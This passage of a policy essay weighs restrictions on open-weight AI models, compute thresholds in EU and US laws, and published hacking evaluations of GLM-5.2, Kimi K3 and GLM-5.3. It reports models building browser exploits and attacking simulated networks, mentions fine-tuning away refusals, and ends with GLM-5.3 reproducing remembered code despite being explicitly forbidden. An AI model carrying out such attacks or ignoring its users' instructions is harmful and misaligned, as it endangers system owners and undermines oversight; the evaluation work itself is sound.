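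Still, the marginal comparison correctly measures what blocking one more model would prevent. Once nine of the ten models are out, blocking the last one prevents only the last 5 percent. But it is a mistake to use that comparison alone. A regulator could fix a baseline on a certain date, require every developer to report its model's abilities against both that baseline and the newest open models, and set a limit for each comparison. It would also have to reassess society's defences over time, because the same model does less damage once people have patched their software.

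### A decision in figures

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together:

Harm averted per year = q × (1 − s) × H

Here q is the yearly chance of a severe event that the release would add, s is the chance that someone else publishes equally capable weights, and H is the damage the event would do. In an invented example, suppose q is 0.5 percent and H is $1 trillion. If nobody else would publish such weights (s = 0), withholding the model's weights averts $5 billion of expected harm a year. If someone else very probably would (s = 0.9), withholding them averts $0.5 billion a year.

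The benefits lost also depend on s, because if an equal model appears anyway, ordinary users can switch to it as easily as attackers can. Suppose the model would bring its users $3 billion a year if there were no substitute, and running and enforcing the restriction costs $0.4 billion either way.

| Yearly amounts, in billions of dollars | No substitute (s = 0) | Substitute likely (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
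| Harm averted | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Benefits lost to users | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Cost of the restriction itself | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net gain from restricting | +1.6 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, the restriction is worthwhile as long as s is below 0.8. The argument that foreign developers will publish anyway therefore supports openness less strongly than it seems to, because a good substitute reduces both the restriction's benefit and its burden on users.

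Nobody knows q to within a factor of ten. If it were 0.05 percent, the restriction would lose $2.9 billion a year even without a substitute. The benefits are uncertain too. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to rely on evidence from related subjects, such as an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output. So people can't use the formula to make the decision, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about.

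The formula also treats s as given, although s depends partly on policy. If three developers each publish because the other two probably will, each is right about its own choice, but a rule that binds all three would change the right choice for all of them. The formula has no term for time, so it assigns no value to a year's delay before equivalent weights appear. A government may care more about avoiding one trillion-dollar catastrophe than about avoiding a thousand billion-dollar accidents, and some harms, such as sexual images, accumulate without any single severe event. If defenders gain more from the model than attackers do, q is negative. The formula also has no term for concentration of power.

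The most important omission is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. In a modified example, the model would bring $8 billion a year in benefits, and nobody else would publish an equally capable one. Experts think there is a 10 percent chance that it adds 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of the trillion-dollar event, and a 90 percent chance that it adds nothing. The average added risk is still 0.5 percentage points, an expected loss of $5 billion a year, so releasing the model now brings an expected net gain of $3 billion a year. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, waiting would give up that $3 billion once, but the developer would then publish only if the model were safe, and the expected gain would rise to $7.2 billion a year.

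That result requires a test that can tell the two cases apart before release. If only widespread use can reveal the danger, waiting provides no information about it.

### Acting before proof

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late to prevent the damage.

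Some researchers, investors and politicians want evidence of risk before governments adopt new AI regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed departing from existing regulation until the marginal risks were understood. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047.

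An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers gives a more exact version, in which risk is the product of probability, consequence and the confidence of those estimates, so a poorly supported danger counts for less. Taken literally, this counts the same doubt twice. An honest estimate of q already allows for the possibility that the danger isn't real, as in the example with one chance in ten, and multiplying by a further factor for low confidence would shrink it again. A better argument would be that people who spend their time imagining disasters probably overestimate q, which would be a reason to correct the estimate once, openly.

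Both sides cite the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science. AI Frontiers notes that the report found the real-world effect of AI on pandemic threats unclear. Özcan and colleagues cite it for a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to moderately skilled attackers. These readings are compatible because researchers could expect future models to help attackers without yet having observed a clear effect.

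Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once made to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but neither it nor the tobacco comparison is evidence of how dangerous a model is.

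More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, such as requirements to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Food law has both substantive rules, such as bans on ingredients, and process rules, such as nutrition labels. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper proposes 15 process rules, including requiring independent risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers, and giving courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

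Some of the 15, such as shutdown procedures and reports on how people use a model, depend on control that the developer of an open model gives up. Labels on AI-generated content also fail, because users can remove them, as Tse and colleagues point out. With open weights, a process rule therefore has to produce most of its evidence before release. The two kinds of rules also become harder to tell apart. A rule that requires an outside assessment before release temporarily forbids release, and a slow or underfunded assessor could turn it into a ban. A deadline for the assessor would remove most of that risk.

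Opponents of process rules worry that they will burden developers and lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do most of what the rules require, and that if the information later persuades legislators to go further, that is a proper use of evidence. The first answer is weaker for universities and small companies, which have made no such promises. Even so, these rules attract unusually wide support. NTIA was willing to require audits of some closed models to forecast what open ones would soon do, and even AI Frontiers would accept compulsory testing.

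### Conditions agreed in advance

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a test result that no model has produced yet and says what it will do if one does, such as withhold the weights until safeguards improve. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because those who expect no danger also expect never to have to act on it. NTIA's indicators and thresholds were a government version of this.

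Tse and colleagues sort open models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk is acceptable even when users strip out the safeguards, and the developer may publish it. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer releases it in stages, gives it only to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining defences are outside the model.

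A weakness of voluntary commitments is that developers can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks. One framework originally ruled out external release of any model that reached a "high" risk threshold. A later version allows deployment if the developer has reduced the risk to a moderate level. Elon Musk's company xAI once required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK test, but later replaced that number with a general criterion that includes a margin of security. The new criterion may be better, since half is an odd standard for honesty, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets it, as they could with the number.

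The wording of the condition matters especially for open weights. The condition "if the model is substantially more dangerous than existing models" sets a threshold that changes as existing models change. A fixed alternative is "if a tester who has removed the safeguards can get the model to complete this attack," and anyone who has the weights and the test materials can repeat the test.

### How earlier warnings fared

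The warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4 faded for different reasons. According to Interconnects, many people expected open text models to become unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2's level and GPT-4's because of disinformation. That didn't happen, because disinformation turned out to be limited by other factors. Warnings about models at GPT-4's level concerned more hypothetical dangers, especially in biology. Open models had passed that level by the time DeepSeek released R1, and six months later even Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse.

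Other warnings came true. People have used open image models to make large numbers of sexual images of real people, and Interconnects, a critic of bans, says that red line was crossed long ago. Some reassurances have also proved wrong, such as the one AI Frontiers gave before Mythos Preview.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and open models have not caused a catastrophe in the seven years since. If they had carried a 0.5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar event in each of those years, as in the invented example, there would have been a 97 percent chance of seeing none. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance would have been 70 percent. By the usual statistical standard, a record this short rules out only yearly chances above about 35 percent, and for most of that time the models were much weaker than today's. The record is therefore good evidence that disaster was not nearly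 certain, but weak evidence about risks of the size that would matter in a cost-benefit calculation.

The record of earlier warnings helps show which new ones deserve attention. The disinformation forecasts were based on the assumption that writing was the hard part, and an analyst who had worked through the existing defences might have noticed that it wasn't. The warnings about images, which held up, specified a particular act, a tool that made it easier and a group of victims. By that standard, the present concern about hacking is serious. Interconnects describes it as far more tangible than the earlier alarms because existing software already has weaknesses. It also notes that when Mythos appeared, outsiders did not know what the model could really do or how much defenders could repair with a few months of private access.

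## Which future models a rule should cover

A law that makes developers test a model before they publish it has to define which models it covers before the test results are known. It can't cover every model, because people publish thousands of fine-tuned versions of open models and few of them add any danger. The law can select models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), by what the model can do in tests, by the size of the company that made it, or by how close it comes to the best model available.

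| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | How a developer could evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Leave some training out of the count, distil a stronger model, or start from someone else's weights | Cheaper chips bring more models over the line, while better methods let capable ones stay under it |
| Tested capability | Partly during training, properly only afterwards | Test little, or test badly | The danger level can stay fixed, but tests become too easy and need replacing |
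| Developer's revenue or spending | Before training | Split the company, or stay small and build on others' work | Slowly, since the leading companies change less often than their models |
| Rank against the best models | After training, if rivals' results are public | Choose tests on which the model looks weak | It always covers a few models, but drops older ones that may still be dangerous |

### The lines in current laws

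The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Article 51* of the act also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Lighter duties apply to all general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for identifying them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

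California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Most obligations apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

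New York now uses the same definitions. Its 2025 bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test. The New York State Senate's final text covers any broadly trained general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. Illinois has since adopted matching definitions.

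| Rule | Compute line | Money test | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | The legislature, after a yearly state review |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (draft of June 2026) | 10^26 | $50 million revenue for any duty, $500 million for the heavier ones | Congress, after yearly recommendations from CAISI |
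| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | $100 million compute cost for the original model | A new state agency, from 2027 |

### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. It then works backward through the model to calculate how much to adjust each weight, which takes about four more operations per weight. The formula uses "weights used per token" because many large models consist of parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

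Mistral Large 4 has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Assume that Mistral trained it on 30 trillion tokens. (This token count is an assumption made for the example.)

6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is 12 percent below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's. It would cross the EU threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. Someone who mistakenly counted all 1 trillion weights would get 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

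Going by published figures, another open model, GLM-5, is also below the EU line. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), says the model's first stage of training used 27 trillion tokens, and BestHub's *GLM-5 Unveiled* says the model uses 40 billion weights per token. That makes about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether the rule covers a model this close to the threshold depends on what counts as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute. The Mistral example comes to 9.8 × 10^24 if the share is 10 percent, just under the EU threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 if it is 20 percent, in which case the EU presumption applies. The recitals of the EU act would count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler,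 2024) would count only the first large run, partly because it is impractical to measure a model again after every fine-tuning.

Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law also has to say whether the lost work counts. If a future model keeps learning while people use it, the law has to say when its training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each state will answer these questions differently, and that developers will choose whichever method keeps them under the threshold.

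### What the count misses

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) also reported that Z.ai had substantially scaled up post-training. Scores rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, from 26.2 to 48.2 on AutomationBench, and from 81.0 to 88.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, an older test. The model's hacking ability also grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Z.ai ran many of these tests itself, but it had little reason to claim falsely that the base was unchanged.

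A regulator who counts only the first large training run gets the same compute total for both models. Including post-training gives GLM-5.3 a higher total, but that would change its legal status only if the extra compute pushed it over the threshold.

Heim and Koessler partly foresaw this. They cited estimates that improvements after the first training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent of the first run's compute. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin. A margin of 20 would lower California's threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^24, which would cover GLM-5 and the Mistral example, along with many models that nobody worries about.

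Distillation is a second gap, because the formula doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model. New York's 2025 bill addressed this with a clause covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the March 2026 amendments removed it. The clause's reach was already limited, because the bill placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill even with the clause.

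A model can also improve without further training if it has more time to work on each answer. OpenAI showed this in September 2024 with o1, which it had trained to reason at length before replying. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. They add that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one problem. GLM-5.3 has three settings for how long it reasons. The provider of a closed model can limit how much it reasons, but a person running downloaded weights is limited only by their hardware.

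### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of this. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risk, but each of these predictions is imprecise. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but defend using it to decide which models to examine more closely. Evaluators would then test those models, and the results would determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental rules under which finding a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller assessment.

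Compute suits the first step because it is easy to calculate and developers plan it in advance. A company that cuts compute to avoid regulation generally has to accept a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares developers who can't afford large training runs.

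*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators benefited from a period when progress came mainly from bigger training runs. They could track purchases of chips and energy to see who was about to build a more capable model, and predict roughly how capable it would be. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. OpenAI released o1 a few months after their paper, and other leading developers soon copied its approach.

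The defence still works against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but less well against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold must do some paperwork and testing, and under EU law can then argue for an exemption. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are openly released. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold therefore helps with open weights only if the Commission uses it before release, and the duty to give notice applies only to models that cross the threshold.

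### Going by capability or rank

Tested capability is the trigger closest to what legislators care about. It would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as different models, and it would catch a distilled model that cost very little. Its main defect is that someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers would have a reason not to investigate dangerous abilities, or not to disclose them, if finding one brought the developer under the law. Some of the properties at issue, such as a tendency to deceive, are still so disputed that a statute could hardly define them.

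These objections are strong against using capability alone to decide which models a law covers. They are much weaker if something else triggers the testing and capability determines what happens next, as Heim and Koessler propose. For models below the compute threshold, a legislature could also require any developer about to publish weights to run a short, inexpensive set of public automated tests. A high score would lead to the full assessment. Developers already run such tests to advertise their models, as Z.ai did. They could still cheat, but others could catch them by repeating the tests after release.

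The EU AI Act already uses rank, defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret these models as a group that changes as the frontier advances, which would oblige the Commission to keep raising the compute threshold. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes something similar for the United States. She wants CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, so that the law stays focused on a relatively small number of models.

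If many models acquire a dangerous capability, a definition can't cover all of them and still apply to only a few models. Leaving some out might be tolerable for closed models, since the newest usually deserve the most attention. For open models, a rule based on rank has the same weakness as the lighter checks in Z.ai's risk framework, because a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any less dangerous. The EU presumption raises this problem too, because a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is inferior to the leaders. The legislature could avoid the problem by comparing models with a fixed level of danger rather than with each other.

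### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies, with sample wording that applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Officials could check this spending in a company's accounts before training begins, without settling what counts as a training operation. Leading companies also change more slowly than their models.

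More fundamentally, they argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might connect a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons to a weaker model that knows a lot. They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the firm because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, are approved one by one because nothing the maker does after shipping a drug makes it more dangerous.

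By Ball and Ramakrishnan's own comparison, published weights are more like the drug. The developer's later conduct can't change the copies people already have, so the model's condition on the day of release matters most. Unlike a drug, though, a model can become riskier when its users modify it. Supervising the company would help protect unreleased weights and make its testing honest, but the law would still need a duty attached to each release. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for such duties within a broader regime.

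Tests based on spending or revenue can also miss some developers, which matters more for open models than for closed ones. A company that distils its rivals' models or starts from someone else's open weights may never spend $1 billion. A revenue test is worse, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before selling anything would be a frontier developer in California and New York but would escape the heavier duties. It would escape all the duties in the federal draft because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, a company must have revenue above $50 million to count as even an ordinary frontier developer under that draft.

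Spending is therefore a better threshold than revenue for open weights, and it works best as an alternative to the compute threshold. If exceeding either one triggers testing, a developer has to evade both to avoid it. The American laws apply their heavier duties only to developers that meet both thresholds, so they cover fewer developers than either threshold would alone.

### Moving the threshold

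When the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute at the frontier would grow 64-fold relative to a fixed threshold in three years.

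It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make a given amount of compute more dangerous. But if the aim is to spare smaller companies, the threshold may need to rise as falling prices put the same compute within their reach. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions, and the amount of compute a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years. If that continued, the run would cost about $18 million in 2028. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless, or better defences in the rest of society, would also justify raising it.

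In the EU, the Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't require a new law. American legislators have been less willing to hand over this power. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but the final version replaced this with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. In New York, the office that administers the act must recommend any updates in an annual report, starting in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Legislators may take months to act on these recommendations, or may not act at all.

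An agency can respond faster than a legislature, but it can also give in to lobbying or expand its own authority. A legislature could limit both risks by setting an upper and a lower bound, letting the agency choose a number between them each year, and requiring it to publish the evidence for its choice.

### Small developers, universities and fine-tuners

The American compute threshold already excludes almost everyone without tens of millions of dollars to spend on one training run. The revenue test narrows coverage further to spare smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft that set the test at $100 million. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The EU's threshold of 10^23 operations is much lower. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $70,000, so university laboratories and small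 companies can reach the threshold, though the duties it triggers are lighter.

People who fine-tune an open model mostly fall outside the American laws. New York's definition covers a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. Excluding fine-tuners is sensible in the ordinary case. If a hospital fine-tuned all the active weights of a model like Mistral Large 4 on a billion tokens of its own notes, it would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/100,000 of the separate threshold for fine-tuning in the vetoed SB 1047.

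The exemption also benefits a company that does heavy post-training on another developer's open weights. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from its own base model, but another company with enough skill and computing power could have done something similar with the public weights of GLM-5.2. Under the New York definition, only that company's own computing would seem to count, however much the model improved. A capability test before publication would identify such a model.

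No trigger of this kind can do much about someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. Such fine-tuning may take even less computing than the hospital's project, and the person doing it has no reason to tell a regulator. The law has to address this through the original developer's tests before release.

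## Testing open models for cyberattack capability

Testers can measure hacking more directly than any other dangerous ability. They can put vulnerable software on an isolated machine, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works, without harming anyone. Between July and October 2026, two government institutes, a rival developer and a security firm published such tests on the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

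### A flawed browser and a simulated company

Many of the published figures come from two tests. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built with the security company Bugcrowd, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the official repair, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can reach up to 16 milestones per flaw, the highest of which involve running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of milestones reached, so a model can score 30 percent without finishing any exploit. The task resembles an attack in the days after a software company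 publishes a repair, when many users haven't installed it yet.

ExploitBench doesn't measure whether a model can find new flaws or prepare an exploit for use in a real attack, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* points out. It also covers only V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), David Brumley of Bugcrowd says the results might not carry over to other software, such as web applications. They could overstate or understate a model's ability there. Security experts have audited Chrome for years, so a model that fails on V8 may still break into software that nobody has checked.

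The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists other limitations: the network has no active defenders or defensive tools, the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a path to the goal. A model that completes all 32 steps can probably take over a small, badly defended network, but the test provides little evidence about whether it could take over an actively defended one.

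### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and finished testing it on 8 July, about three weeks after its release. The model scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also solved 39 percent of a set of difficult security puzzles, of which GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. (UK AISI put it four to seven months behind the frontier.)

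For these tests, CAISI had the closed models' outside filters switched off but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. Those refusals could make an open model look weaker than it would be for an attacker who had removed them, but they probably made little difference here. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

The test of Kimi K3 was better timed. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their preliminary results on 23 July, so officials had an independent assessment before anyone could download the model. However, the institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

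| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits | Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | Complete network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% (21% in CAISI's own report) | Not reported | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest closed models | 57% (Mythos Preview, in CAISI's own report) | 20 of 41, on average | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

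Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but fell well short of the best closed models. Its 32 percent on ExploitBench came entirely from partial progress, since it never got as far as running its own code. For a defender, the difference between 32 percent with no finished exploits and 57 percent with many is much larger than the gap in scores.

The single complete network attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hinder later ones, as in the simulation. The test leaves out defenders, and in a guarded network the first failure might alert them and end the attack.

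### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave early access to selected security partners. EvoLink, which sells access to the model, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

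In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks to date and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic published test results on 29 September that sounded more alarming. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times.

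Those counts are success rates of 12.2 and 13.7 percent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one test to the next) would be:

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two models runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. If the models were equally good, about half of all such tests would show a gap at least as large as the one observed.

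However, the 410 attempts were not independent. They covered only 41 flaws, with ten attempts per flaw, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will often manage it again. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could mean that it exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or that it exploited almost every flaw once or twice. A model of the second kind would be much more useful to a patient attacker, who could use it to exploit nearly any flaw in the set after enough attempts.

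Statisticians adjust for such repetition by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per flaw and ρ is how strongly the results for the same flaw are correlated. If ρ were 0.5 (a figure chosen for illustration), the 410 attempts would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and the uncertainty would grow from about 4.6 points either way to about 11. Both models were tested on the same flaws, so a flaw-by-flaw comparison would recover some of the lost precision. Even so, the test can't show that the two models are equal, only that any difference is too small for 41 flaws to reveal.

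Anthropic also ran a private test of 100 tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 percent, GLM-5.3 on 4 percent, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one of them would have all four about one time in eight.

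More striking results came from sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with the model. Kumari reported that they found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, wireless and graphics drivers, and network device software. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. These demonstrations don't give a success rate, because they were run by experts who knew what to ask for and there is no count of the failures. But they do show a skilled person working with a model, which is how a serious attacker would use one, and neither of the two standard tests measures that.

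### Months behind, or level?

CAISI's and Anthropic's findings are compatible despite their apparent disagreement, because they compared GLM-5.3 with different baselines. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, announced in April, while CAISI compared it with a frontier that had advanced by the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. A model that matches the best system of four months earlier is roughly four months behind. Z.ai's own figures support this. Its 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but far below the 78 percent that Z.ai listed for Mythos 5, the June model.

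Anthropic's fixed comparison matters more for deciding whether a release is dangerous, because unpatched software stays vulnerable even as frontier models improve. CAISI's comparison is more useful for predicting when open models will match today's closed ones.

Scores from different reports are hard to compare. In the benchmark paper's test, Mythos Preview, given occasional hints to keep it going, built full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51 percent. In Anthropic's test, the same model succeeded in under 14 percent of attempts. The benchmark paper appears to count the flaws exploited over about three attempts each, while Anthropic counted individual attempts. The hints and limits on running time may also have differed. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12 percent with the joint test's 20 full exploits out of 41 therefore doesn't show that the model is at a quarter of the frontier, because the two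 figures measure different things.

### Hacking or remembering?

V8 is open-source software and its old flaws are public, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. ExploitBench reduces this problem by including flaws for which nobody has published an exploit. But it came out in May 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and before Z.ai finished GLM-5.3. Z.ai could therefore have trained on it, deliberately or by accident, although nobody has shown that this happened. Anthropic could not have used it to train the April version of Mythos Preview.

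Irregular, an AI security company, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a remembered copy of the original code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights.

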